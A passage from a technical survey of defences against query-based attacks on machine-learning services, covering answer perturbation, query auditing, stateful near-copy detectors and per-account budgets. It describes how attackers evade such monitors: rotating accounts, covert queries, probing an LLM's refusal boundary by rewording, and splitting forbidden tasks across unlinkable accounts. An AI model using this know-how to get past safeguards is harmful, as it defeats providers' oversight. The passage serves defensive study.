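In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the number from 50 to 5. When r is 1, the error is a constant offset, so a single pair reveals the exact difference.

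Persistent noise fails against optimization if it changes too erratically from one picture to the next or barely changes. To mislead an attacker for long, the error has to change steadily in the direction that hides the attacker's progress.

### Gradient confusion

The defence that Javeri and colleagues propose produces this kind of error. For each query, it calculates how the gap between the top two scores changes with each pixel. It then searches for altered scores whose slope points as far as possible from the true slope, while keeping the top label the same. The alteration involves no randomness, so repeating a query gives the same answer.

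Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per picture. On CIFAR-10, gradient confusion did not reduce accuracy, while random noise in the input reduced it by one percentage point.

| Attack, and what the limit on changes covers | No defence | Input noise | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, overall change | 87.8% | 24.9% | 4.2% |
| Square Attack, change per pixel | 99.4% | 80.5% | 30.7% |
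| SignAttack, change per pixel | 99.0% | 66.5% | 14.5% |
| BruSLeAttack, number of pixels | 79.8% | 82.9% | 38.6% |

The results on ImageNet were less uniform. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, gradient confusion reduced Square Attack's success under the per-pixel limit from 97.9 to 33.8 percent. AAA, a defence from 2022 that also alters the scores, reduced it to 26.7 percent.

The attacks seem to stall rather than slow down. In the case with a 4.2 percent success rate, the successful runs took only 21 queries on average, so the remaining queries hardly helped. If the defence had merely made each step require more queries, we would expect more late successes.

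The reason the attacks stall is less clear. During Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the slope the attacker saw differed from the true slope by 25 to 28 degrees on average, and on ImageNet many deviations were near 50 degrees. Javeri and colleagues prove that two slopes θ degrees apart give opposite signs for θ/180 of small random changes. That is about 15 percent at 27 degrees and 28 percent at 50 degrees, so most comparisons still have the right sign. Javeri and colleagues note that the angles don't establish the cause.

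If the alteration changes the individual scores by at most ξ in total, the reported gap can differ from the true gap by at most ξ, and a comparison of two gaps can be wrong by at most 2ξ. With ξ = 0.05, any step that lowers the true gap by more than 0.1 must appear as a decrease. Javeri and colleagues set ξ to 0.5, which is large enough in principle to hide a fall in the gap from 1 to 0.

Gradient confusion distorts the scores for honest users who rely on them. On ImageNet, the average total change was 0.58, which exceeds the nominal limit, perhaps because the defence rescales the scores after its search. A change of that size is like moving 0.29 of the probability from one label to others, so a score of 0.90 could appear as 0.61. Random noise in the input changed the scores by 0.11 on average, and none of the other defences in the comparison exceeded 0.33. Gradient confusion also increased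 the model's running time by about 15 percent.

Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers, one that averages ten answers to each query and one that reverses direction when progress stops. The more successful attacker reached 30.1 percent against gradient confusion, 36.2 percent against a defence that rescales scores at random, and 40.5 percent against AAA. The averaging attacker is a weak test here because repeating a query returns the same answer. A harder test would let the attacker study the defence on a surrogate and learn to estimate the true scores from the altered ones. The defence never changes the top label, so label-only attacks work as well as they would without it.

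### Copying a model through noisy answers

For model extraction, a constant offset is far more useful. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, consider a service that answers each query x with f(x) + e, where f is the service's function and e is an error the provider chooses. The utility loss U is the average squared error in the answers. The attacker builds a copy of f from n answers, and the protection is the average squared difference between the copy and f, in the worst case over all functions of a certain kind. A good defence makes this difference large for a given U.

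In their first theorem, the attacker copies by nearest neighbours. To predict the answer for a new input, the copy averages the answers to the k most similar queries. A larger k averages out more noise but includes less similar inputs. Wang and colleagues assume that f has no steep jumps, that inputs have d numerical features, and that honest users and attackers send the same kinds of queries. The copy's error is then

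- at most of the order of n^(−2/d) without a defence
- of the order of (U/n)^(2/(d+2)) with independent noise
- of the order of U with a constant offset.

For two features and a utility loss of 0.01, the orders of magnitude are as follows.

| Queries | No defence | Independent noise | Constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.00003 | 0.01 |

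An attacker can reduce independent noise by averaging over more neighbours as the queries accumulate. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset, because every neighbour has the same error. Both defences add the same squared error to the answers honest users receive.

The theorem also shows that no defence in this setting can push the copy's error above the order of U. This is because an attacker can set k to 1 and reuse the nearest answer, which is about as wrong as the answers honest users receive.

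This protection is fragile in practice, because an attacker who knows the true score of a single input can work out the offset and subtract it from every score. The attacker may even be able to infer the offset without a known score, for example if clear pictures of cats all score 0.90 when they should score almost 1. The theorem also has little relevance to photographs, because nearest-neighbour copying needs about 10 billion exact answers to reach an error of 0.01 with only ten features, and a photograph has far more.

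A defender can push the copy's error above U when the attacker uses a different copying method. In the second theorem, the attacker fits a polynomial and chooses its degree using a statistical criterion. The defence, Order Disguise, shapes the errors to resemble a polynomial of too high a degree. The attacker adopts that degree, and the copy's error can then exceed U by a factor that grows without limit. With independent noise, the copy's error would typically be only about U/n.

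Order Disguise requires the defender to know how the attacker will build the copy and to see all the queries before answering any of them. In the simulation, Wang and colleagues set the utility loss so high that the errors were about as large as the signal. Order Disguise was the only defence that made the copy less accurate than the answers themselves, but few customers would pay for answers with errors that large.

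Wang and colleagues also tested a classifier that detects toxic comments. Its training set had about 160,000 sentences, yet 1,000 queries were enough to build a copy with 85 percent accuracy. Two defences that altered each answer separately made almost no difference. A third, Misleading Shift, moved every answer towards the label most common among the queries. The copy then gave nearly every comment the same label and found almost no toxic ones.

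These successes do not carry over to optimization. If the service adds the same constant c to every score, the attacker computes

(f(x + u) + c) − (f(x) + c) = f(x + u) − f(x),

and every comparison comes out as it would without the defence. Misleading Shift has the same weakness when there are two labels and the favoured label stays the same. It adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, so an input with a higher true score still gets a higher reported score.

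Wang and colleagues also analyse noise whose correlation between answers fades slowly over time. With two features, a utility loss of 0.01 and a correlation that falls as the tenth root of the distance between queries, 10 million queries leave the copy with an error of about 0.002, compared with 0.00003 under independent noise. But this correlation helps an optimizer who sends the two queries of a pair one after the other, because much of the shared error cancels. A provider therefore has to decide which attack to defend against before choosing the noise.

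### Grouping the answers

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) avoids random noise because an attacker can reduce the noise to its average by repeating queries. The stronger of its two defences, ModelGuard-S, replaces each set of scores with a representative from a list specific to the top label. The service returns the first representative within a fixed distance of the true scores. If there is none, it adds the true scores to the list as a new representative.

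Taking the first match instead of the closest keeps the answers consistent. In a version that took the closest, the list grew between two rounds of 50,000 queries, and in one test 2,335 answers changed. An attacker could infer from each change that the true scores lay near the edge between two groups, and could average the two answers to reduce the typical error in the affected scores from 0.300 to 0.193.

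Tang and colleagues compared attackers who trained a copy of the model directly on the returned scores with attackers who knew about the defence and first tried to reconstruct the true scores. This table shows the copy's accuracy on Caltech256, a set of pictures in 256 categories. The original model reached 85.7 percent.

| Defence | Copy trained directly | Best copy over all attacks |
|---|---|---|
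| None | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| MAD, which distorts the slopes used in training | 66.2% | 82.8% |
| ModelGuard-W, the weaker version | 56.0% | 80.8% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| Top label only | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 75.2% |

MAD and ModelGuard-W protect very well until the attacker adapts, but then they lose almost all of their protection because the attacker can largely reverse the distortion they add to the scores. ModelGuard-S returns the same answer for many different sets of scores, so an attacker can at best estimate the middle of the group.

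How much this helps depends on the number of labels. On a data set of 200 bird species, ModelGuard-S lowered the accuracy of the best copy from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, it lowered accuracy only from 87.9 to 85.4 percent, because the labels alone are enough to train a good copy.

The coarser scores still have some value to honest users. People often use scores to recognise pictures unlike anything in the training data, which tend to get lower scores. Tang and colleagues measured how often a familiar picture scores higher than an unfamiliar one. It did so at least 80 percent of the time when the permitted distance was 0.75 or less, compared with 50 percent, the level of chance, when the service returned only labels. The accuracy figures in the table come from a larger distance of 1.0.

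Against optimization, ModelGuard-S should behave much like coarse rounding, since an attacker can still work at the edges between groups.

### Noise only near the boundary

ModelGuard-S never alters the top label. A defence called the boundary differentially private layer does the reverse and randomizes the label itself, but only for inputs close to the boundary. According to Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, it gives the wrong one of two labels inside this zone with probability

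p = 1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε).

Comparing two inputs in the zone explains the formula. Their reported labels agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² if their true labels are the same, and 2p(1 − p) if they differ. With this p, the first probability is exactly e^ε times the second. The layer therefore applies differential privacy to the comparison between two answers, which a label-only attacker relies on.

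For ε = 0.01, p is about 0.46, and a label in the zone is little better than a coin toss. If the service drew a new label each time an input was repeated, an attacker would need about 840 answers to learn that input's true label with 98 percent reliability. Persistent errors would prevent an attacker from doing this by repeating the exact input, but not by submitting near-identical inputs.

Xian and colleagues prove a result about copying that resembles the ceiling found by Wang and colleagues. Suppose the service replaces the label with a coin toss for 20 percent of queries, so that 10 percent of the labels honest users get are wrong. If the attacker also considers it possible that all the true labels for those queries are reversed, they cannot tell from the answers which version is correct. They have to guess, and the copy is wrong on 10 percent of inputs on average. If the service instead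 flips each label with the same probability, below one half, the attacker can eventually recover the model exactly.

Xian and colleagues report experiments by the layer's developers in which the service labelled about 90 percent of 1,000 queries correctly, and the copy agreed with the original on about 62 percent of inputs. As the number of queries rose to 20,000, both figures moved towards 80 percent. The service's accuracy was measured on the attacker's queries, so honest users whose inputs lie further from the boundary may lose less accuracy.

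An attacker who only wants a misclassified picture can get past the noisy zone, because the answers are exact again on the far side. The attacker can also detect the near edge. If the errors of neighbouring pictures are independent, ten neighbours in the zone that are truly cats would all be labelled "cat" only about once in 500 times, so any mixture of labels reveals the zone. The layer mainly forces the attacker to change the picture a little more, which can still defeat an attack if the limit on that change is tight.

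## Can a service recognise and refuse probing queries?

Rounding and noise change answers for honest users as well as attackers. Query auditing could be more selective, because it refuses only the queries that would reveal too much. But database researchers found that working out what a set of answers reveals can take an impractical amount of computation, and that a refusal can itself reveal a secret.

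### Limits on overlap

One form of auditing takes little computation because it checks only how much queries overlap. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) studied how hard it is to protect a database from users who infer new facts from a series of answers. Suppose each query returns the total salary of at least k people, and no two queries may share more than r people. A snooper who knows none of the individual salaries then needs at least (2k − 1)/r queries to find one.

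To isolate Dev's salary, the snooper adds some totals and subtracts others until everyone else cancels out. Each added total contains at least k − 1 people besides Dev, all of whom must also appear in subtracted totals. Each subtracted total can share at most r people with an added one, so the snooper needs at least (k − 1)/r subtracted totals. Likewise, each subtracted total contains at least k people, all of whom must appear in added totals, so the snooper needs at least k/r added totals. If every total must cover at least 100 people and any two can share at most 5, the snooper needs at least 20 of each kind, or 40 in all.

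Setting a minimum query size and limiting the overlap between queries severely restricts honest users. In a database of 10,000 people, suppose every total must cover at least 1,000 people and any two totals may share at most one person. Eleven such totals would need at least 10,945 different people, so the system can answer at most ten different queries and must refuse any others.

### The cost of an exact audit

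The audit expert's matrix method is more precise for totals of salaries, but it can fail for yes-or-no facts, as an example from Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, shows. Suppose the database records who has a certain disease, and a snooper learns three counts:

- Ana, Ben and Dev: 1 case
- Ben and Chloe: 1 case
- Ana and Chloe: 1 case

The matrix method would have allowed all three queries, because if the values could be any numbers, many solutions would fit and nobody's value would be certain. But each person either has the disease or does not. Ana and Ben must have the same status, since each is the opposite of Chloe. They can't both be ill, because the first count would then be at least 2. So Ana and Ben are healthy, and Chloe and Dev are ill.

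Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000) that checking counts of this kind for disclosure is coNP-complete in general. A fast method for every case would therefore also solve a large class of other problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve. They found a fast method for counts over ranges of a single attribute, such as everyone who joined between two dates, but the problem is already hard with ranges over two attributes. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) later determined which classes of statistical queries an auditor can check quickly, and showed that all the others are coNP-complete if a plausible conjecture holds.

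An auditor can avoid the computation by using a stricter rule than necessary. Shmatikov describes one from Kleinberg and colleagues that allows a set of counts if every person has a partner with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two people's values would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal which of them has the disease. The rule also refuses many harmless sets of queries.

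An exact auditor for an AI service would have to consider every model that fits the answers given so far, and check whether the fact the provider wants to hide is the same in all of them. This looks infeasible for a model with billions of parameters. A provider could instead review its logs afterwards, which Shmatikov calls offline auditing. That leaves more time for computation, but the provider would find a leak only after it had happened.

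### When a refusal gives the answer away

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim found in 2005 that even a perfectly accurate auditor can leak information through its refusals. For example, the four members of Dev's department earn 41,000, 52,000, 47,000 and 63,000, and the snooper knows that no two salaries are equal. The system answers queries about the highest salary in a group unless the answer would reveal someone's salary.

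The snooper first asks for the highest salary among all four and gets 63,000, which could belong to any of them. The snooper then asks for the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Chloe. The true answer, 52,000, would show that Dev earns 63,000, so the auditor refuses. But if Ana, Ben or Chloe earned 63,000, the answer would have been 63,000 again and the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The refusal therefore reveals Dev's salary as surely as the answer would have.

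Even without knowing in advance whom to leave out, the snooper finds the top earner in half of all groups of four. The first person left out has the highest salary one time in four. If the system answers, the snooper leaves out a second person as well, who is the top earner in a third of the remaining cases. By dividing a large database into groups of four, the snooper learns one exact salary in eight on average, although the auditor has refused every query whose answer would have exposed anyone.

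Kenthapadi notes in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that earlier work had overlooked this problem, and that an attacker could use some of the proposed auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. A refusal can also reveal values when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, all values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor is meant to prevent anyone from working out a value to within 1. If it refuses to give the sum of the first two values, both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. If it then reveals that the second and third add up to 50, the first two must be close to 0 and the third close to 50. The attacker now knows all three values almost exactly, even though the one answer given had passed the auditor's safety check.

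The remedy is a simulatable auditor, which decides whether to refuse a query without looking at its true answer. It uses only the query itself and the earlier queries and answers. The snooper has all of this information too and could predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing about the data.

After the first answer of 63,000, a simulatable auditor checks every answer the second query might have. An answer below 63,000 would expose Dev, so the auditor refuses. It would also have refused if Ben had been the top earner. It can still answer a query about Ana, Ben and two people from another department, because every possible answer leaves at least two candidates for each figure.

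The simulatable auditor refuses more queries. In three out of four groups, it refuses the second query even though answering would have been harmless. For counts of yes-or-no facts, a strict version would have to refuse every query, because a count over 1,000 people might in principle be 1,000, which would expose all of them. Kenthapadi therefore also proposes a probabilistic definition of disclosure. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a later method that avoids leaking information through refusals when users mix sums, maxima, minima and other statistics.

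### Refusals that depend on the model's verdict

A language model that refuses requests it classifies as harmful resembles the auditor that looks at the true salaries. The user couldn't have predicted the verdict, so a refusal reveals up to 1 bit about the boundary between allowed and refused requests. A user who rewords the request and tries again learns whether the new wording falls on the other side of that boundary, which amounts to label-only access with "allowed" and "refused" as the labels.

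A refusal is simulatable if it depends only on the user's own queries and the answers they have already received. A rule against sending more than 50 nearly identical photographs would qualify. The service could apply it without using the classifier, so an attacker would learn nothing about the boundary between cats and dogs from a refusal.

Refusals of harmful requests are much harder to fit into this scheme, because they are useful only when they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in ways a simple public rule can't. A provider could publish a list of forbidden topics and refuse everything that touches them. Like the simulatable auditor, it would then also refuse many harmless requests, such as a chemistry teacher's questions about a listed topic.

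As a compromise, the service could have the model judge one request from each group of similar requests and repeat that verdict for the rest. Each group would then leak at most 1 bit, however often the attacker reworded the request. Some of the repeated verdicts would be wrong near the boundary, and the scheme works only if the service can tell which requests belong to the same group.

Predictable refusals also let attackers plan around the refusal rule. This matters less in databases, where a correct simulatable auditor refuses every query whose answer could expose an exact value. An AI service can check only whether queries look similar, so an attacker may find a permitted series that reveals as much as the refused queries would. Keeping the rule secret makes planning harder, but every refusal then reveals something about the rule.

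### Looking for near-copies

Like an overlap limit, stateful detection for AI models checks whether queries have too much in common, without calculating what the answers reveal. It relies on the assumption that honest users seldom send many near-copies of one input.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the approach for image classifiers that return only a label. Their detector handles each query as follows:

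1. It converts the picture into a short list of numbers, called an encoding, and stores it with the user's earlier ones for a limited time.
2. It finds the k stored encodings closest to the new one and computes their average distance from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query as part of an attack.
4. The service cancels the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which query raised the alarm.

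The encoding comes from a neural network. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would be easy to evade, because shifting or rotating a picture slightly changes most of its pixels. Chen and colleagues trained the network on two pairs of pictures at a time, one similar and one dissimilar, by minimising

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²),

where e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of the similar pair and e₃ and e₄ those of the dissimilar pair. The first term pulls similar pictures together. The second pushes dissimilar ones apart until the distance between them reaches m.

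Chen and colleagues chose the detector's threshold so that it would flag 0.1 percent of the training pictures if they arrived in random order. The detector easily recognised the leading attacks of the time, and it still worked when attackers disguised each query before sending it. It could not detect an attacker who prepared the picture on a surrogate model, so the researchers combined it with a model trained to resist such pictures.

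A detector that averages over many neighbouring queries cannot raise an alarm until an account has sent enough of them, so every new account can send some queries undetected. Li, Shan and colleagues measured 52 to 54 queries before the first alarm in *Blacklight* (2022). In one of their examples, an attacker who moved to a new account after each alarm got answers to 322 of 328 queries and completed the attack.

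Blacklight compares each query with stored queries from all accounts. It first sorts the colour values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide. For small pictures, it then slides a window of 20 values across the result and converts each window into a hash, a code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Up to 50 of these hashes form the picture's fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares enough hashes with a stored one, the service refuses the query.

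A rough calculation shows why this catches small changes. If a change moves every colour value by 1, each value has about a 1 in 50 chance of entering another bin. A window of 20 values then stays the same 67 percent of the time, so about 33 of the 50 hashes should still match. If the change moves every value by 5, a window stays the same only 12 percent of the time, so about 6 hashes should match.

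Li and colleagues tested eight attacks, which usually need thousands of queries. Blacklight detected seven of them after 2 to 9 queries and the eighth after fewer than 50 on average. When the service refused every query it flagged, no attack succeeded. Fingerprints are also much faster to compare. With one million stored pictures, the detector by Chen and colleagues would have added about 240 times the classifier's running time to each query. But Blacklight's storage is finite, so the service has to clear it every day or two.

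### The 2026 re-evaluation

Attackers later defeated both systems by adapting to them. Developers then built new detectors that reportedly reduced the success of adaptive attackers to zero. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these. GWAD examines how each query differs from the previous one, QPA links similar queries into graphs and looks for suspicious ones, and AdvQDet compares encodings from a network trained to recognise altered pictures.

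None of the three fully withstood the tests. When attacks could change each colour value by up to 5 percent of its range, they succeeded on more than 99 percent of pictures against GWAD, about two thirds against QPA and 39 percent against AdvQDet. This ranking is only rough, because the figures for QPA and AdvQDet combine several attempts per picture and GWAD was tested on smaller pictures than the other two. GWAD flagged fewer than 1 percent of the attack's queries at this limit. AdvQDet flagged about half, but many of the attacks still succeeded using the answers to the other half.

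AdvQDet did much better against an attacker who did not adapt to it. A standard attack succeeded on 4.5 percent of the pictures, always with its first query, when the detector had nothing to compare it with. Testing a detector only against standard attacks can therefore make it look nearly perfect. When AdvQDet was combined with random cropping of the input, the adaptive attacker's success fell from 39 to 21.5 percent, though an attacker allowed more queries regained some of the loss.

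The defences shared the weakness of having to clear their memory. According to Ali and colleagues, AdvQDet needs about 95 gigabytes to store 100 queries from each of a million users, and QPA resets its graphs every 24 hours. QPA's developers argued that an attack that waited for each reset would take 333 days on average, but this assumes the first alarm comes after about 18 queries. The adaptive attacks made far more queries before the first alarm, because QPA flagged only a small share of them.

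AdvQDet also confused pictures that honest users need to tell apart. Ali and colleagues measured how often it raised an alarm because a traffic sign resembled a different kind of sign.

| Sign | False alarms, looser threshold | False alarms, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.1% | 6.7% |
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |

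When AdvQDet matches a new picture to an earlier one, it returns the stored answer for the earlier picture. If the match is correct and the earlier picture came from the same user, this is close to a simulatable response, because the user already knows the answer. If the match is false, a driver-assistance system that sends a picture of an 80 speed-limit sign might get the answer for a different limit.

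### A ceiling on detection

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) tried to calculate how well any detector of near-copies can perform. They started with a simplified model in which the detector rounds each of a picture's d values to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if all the rounded values match those of an earlier query.

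Each ordinary picture belongs to its own cell of this grid and varies around the centre. A picture that strays out of its cell counts as a false alarm, and α stands for the probability of this. The attacker adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation β to every value. β is the spread of the attack, measured in cell widths. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the paper's limit on the detection rate is

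1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d · (1 − α).

This formula contains a mistake. The expression 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) is the probability that one value leaves its cell, starting from the centre. Raised to the power d, it becomes the probability that every value leaves. But the detector requires all the values to match, so the attacker escapes as soon as a single value leaves. The line of the proof just before the formula has the right event, in which the largest of the errors exceeds 0.5. Its probability is one minus the probability that every value stays, so the correct limit is

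1 − [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d] · (1 − α).

The correction makes a large difference. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the two formulas give the following limits.

| Spread β | Limit as printed | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.125 | practically 100% | 82.3% |
| 0.15 | practically 100% | 7.2% |
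| 0.2 | practically 100% | 0.1% |

The printed formula does not effectively restrict the detector at any of these spreads. Under the corrected formula, the upper limit on detection falls from almost complete detection at a spread of 0.1 to roughly the false-alarm rate at 0.2, where the detector is no better than raising alarms at random. At a spread of 0.2, each value leaves its cell only 1.2 percent of the time, but about 38 of the 3,072 values still do so.

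The sudden fall is a consequence of requiring an exact match. Blacklight needs only part of a fingerprint to match, so it can tolerate some values that change bins. For such detectors, Hooda and colleagues offer a more general theorem. It assumes that the distance between two encodings is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the pictures. If M is the average distance between two ordinary pictures, then

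detection rate ≤ Pr[‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α)],

where δ is the attacker's random change and ‖δ‖ its length. With many values, this length is almost always close to β√d. Since K_U is at least as large as K_L, the limit stays near 100 percent until β√d is about as large as M. At that point, the altered picture is as far from the original as an unrelated picture would be. The theorem is correct, but it hardly restricts a detector in the range where attackers operate.

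The experiments are more useful here. Hooda and colleagues ran Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, on up to a million pictures. At every spread they tried, detecting more attack queries meant more false alarms, and a larger spread made this trade-off worse. On the large photographs of ImageNet, both detectors did badly once the spread exceeded 0.01. However, a larger spread also puts attackers at some disadvantage, as larger steps do when attackers use them against rounding.

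### Queries that look ordinary

An attacker who wants to copy a model doesn't need to keep their queries near one input. This makes extraction harder to detect than the search for a misclassified picture, although protecting a fixed secret at first seemed the more natural task for database methods.

Ari Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proved a limit for this case. His theorem concerns defences that observe a client's queries and decide whether to accept the client, without altering the answers. He asks for two properties:

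- Completeness: the defence lets benign clients, whose queries follow the expected distribution, use the model freely.
- Soundness: the defence catches clients who are trying to reconstruct the model and prevents them from succeeding.

Karchmer shows that no efficient defence can be sound and satisfy even a basic form of completeness for models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute, meaning a tree whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input features. A defence with both properties would prevent anyone from efficiently copying a model that is hard to learn from ordinary queries, because it would answer only clients whose queries look ordinary.

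The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption called learning parity with noise. Suppose someone has a secret string of bits. They repeatedly choose a random set of positions and report whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but a fixed share of the reports is wrong. Anyone could find the string quickly by solving linear equations if all the reports were correct, but the errors make every known method very slow on long strings. Karchmer needs the subexponential version, which assumes that even some algorithms with very long running times fail.

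If the assumption holds, an attacker can generate queries that look random to every efficient observer but contain a hidden structure. The attacker knows the structure and can use it to reconstruct the tree from the answers. Karchmer had developed this idea, called covert learning, with Ran Canetti in 2021. The queries don't have to depend on earlier answers, so the service has no pattern of adaptation to detect.

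This is stricter than the limit based on total variation distance, which allows a test unlimited running time. Covert queries may be far from benign ones in total variation distance, and a provider with unlimited computing power could then distinguish them, but a real provider has to decide in a reasonable time.

The theorem leaves several cases open. The main result applies when ordinary inputs look like independent coin tosses. Karchmer extends the technique to other distributions with independent features, but only for models that depend on a small number of them (one that grows with the logarithm of the total). Neither result covers photographs or text, whose features are far from independent. A neural network can compute a small decision tree, so no defence of this kind can be complete and sound for every network, but a particular network may still be protectable. The theorem also gives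 no practical estimate of how many queries an attacker needs, and it doesn't cover defences that add errors to the answers or check who the client is. It doesn't apply to an attacker who wants one particular photograph misclassified, because many of that attacker's queries have to be close to the same input.

Some attackers can look like ordinary users without cryptography. In the benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three detectors on two ways of copying a language model. In the first, SeqKD, the attacker sends prompts from a fixed pool, 80 percent of which comes from real chatbot conversations. In the second, QEDKS, the attacker starts with three questions and generates nearly a thousand more by using templates and following up on the model's answers.

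Each attack sent 1,000 queries, which the detectors checked in 20 batches of 50. Liu and colleagues had set the thresholds on 16 batches of benign queries, then measured false alarms on four more.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Benign batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

MMD and SEAT flagged every batch of generated questions, probably because the templates and follow-ups give these questions a distinctive distribution. They flagged almost none of the batches from the fixed pool. The 5 percent in the table is a single batch, which is no better than chance, since the thresholds were meant to flag about 5 percent of benign traffic.

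SEAT had looked much stronger against an earlier type of attack. Hooda and colleagues mention that it could force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. Those attackers made new queries by slightly altering old ones, which a similarity detector could catch. A list of ordinary questions contains few such near-copies.

The false-alarm figures are much less certain than the contrast between the two attacks, because each comes from only four benign batches. PRADA's 25 percent is one batch. MMD and SEAT flagged none, but a detector that wrongly flags half of all benign batches would still have about a 6 percent chance of flagging none of the four, so these results don't show that either detector would be acceptable to honest users.

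## Do per-user budgets hold against many accounts?

With a query budget, the service counts what each user has received and stops answering at a limit. It doesn't have to judge whether a query looks suspicious, so an attacker gains nothing by making queries look ordinary. But the service can only keep this count by account, and one person may hold many accounts.

### Two kinds of budget

A cap on leakage weights each answer by how much it could reveal, instead of counting all answers equally as a cap on queries does. With a budget of 1,000 bits, a user could get 1,000 labels of "allowed" or "refused" but only about 150 scores with two decimal places.

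The drawback of measuring budgets in bits is that the true leak depends on what the attacker already knows. Differential privacy systems avoid this by measuring budgets in ε. Before answering a query, the system checks whether the account has enough ε left and, if so, deducts the amount the query uses. An analyst with a total of 5.5 could ask the earlier question about Dev five times, since each answer uses 1.1. The system can also offer a rougher answer that uses less ε. When the total runs out, it stops answering.

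The owner still has to decide whether analysts share one privacy budget. A census bureau avoids the question by publishing the same tables to everyone, so readers who compare their copies learn nothing new. In a system that answers analysts individually from a shared budget, collusion gains them nothing, but the first few to arrive can use up the whole budget. If each analyst has a separate budget, the guarantee holds only as long as they don't compare answers. For example, if 100 analysts each have a total ε of 0.1, their pooled answers have a total ε of 10 under simple composition, or about 5.8 under advanced composition with a δ of one in a million.

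A third option is to assume a maximum number of colluding analysts. If at most ten of 1,000 analysts collude and the owner wants to limit their combined ε to 1, each analyst can have a budget of 0.1. Splitting a total of 1 equally among all 1,000 would give each only 0.001. A research institute that knows its analysts can make this assumption. A public AI service can't, because one person can open as many accounts as the attack needs.

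### The price of a hundred accounts

If an attack needs 100,000 queries and the service allows each account 1,000, the attacker needs 100 accounts. Switching accounts doesn't set the attack back, because the attacker keeps the earlier answers. If the attacker can get 100 accounts that the service can't link, the cap only adds the cost of those accounts.

With N queries at a price p each, a cap of c queries per account and a cost of a for each account, the attacker pays

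N · p + (N/c) · a.

The second term is the contribution of the cap. For 100,000 queries, it comes to the following.

| Cap per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $1 per account | Cost at $20 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | $10 | $200 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $100 | $2,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

A provider can raise this cost by lowering the cap, which also affects honest users, or by making accounts more expensive. If the cap applies per day, the attacker can use one account for 100 days instead of 100 accounts for one day.

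The total leakage allowed by a per-user cap also grows with the number of accounts. If an attacker can extract 10 bits on average through each account, a hundred accounts could in principle be enough to extract all of a hidden prompt with 1,000 bits of uncertainty.

Query caps also miss attacks that need few queries. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of attacks on language model safeguards depends heavily on the number of calls allowed. It also found that many attacks need fewer than 100 calls per request, so a cap of 1,000 would not stop them.

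### When honest users ask for the same thing

A leakage budget should in theory work better against attacks that need few queries, because it limits how much the answers reveal in total. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works when the service can't tell who collects the answers. Their attacker divides a forbidden task into parts that the service would allow anyone to request, and combines the answers elsewhere. A monitor that knew which requests belonged together could stop this, so the attacker spreads the requests over unlinkable accounts.

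Sun and colleagues first consider an ideal defender with unlimited computing power. It sees every request from every account and knows exactly which accounts the service can link. It may also know precisely what each request contributes to each task. Its only missing information is who ends up with the answers. If three accounts ask for the three parts of a task, they may belong to three honest users or to one attacker. If the service's records are the same in both cases, the defender can't tell the cases apart by analyzing the text further.

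The cost of stopping the attack therefore depends on honest demand. Suppose ten honest users ask for the first part of a task, 20 for the second and 40 for the third. Withholding any one part is enough, so the cheapest plan is to refuse everyone who asks for the first part, at a cost of ten wrongful refusals. If the defender tosses a coin and does this only half the time, it makes five wrongful refusals on average and stops the attack half the time. For a collection of tasks, the lowest success rate that the defender can force on the attacker is

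1 − B/D,

where B is the average number of wrongful refusals. D is the number of honest requests for each task's least requested part, added up over all tasks.

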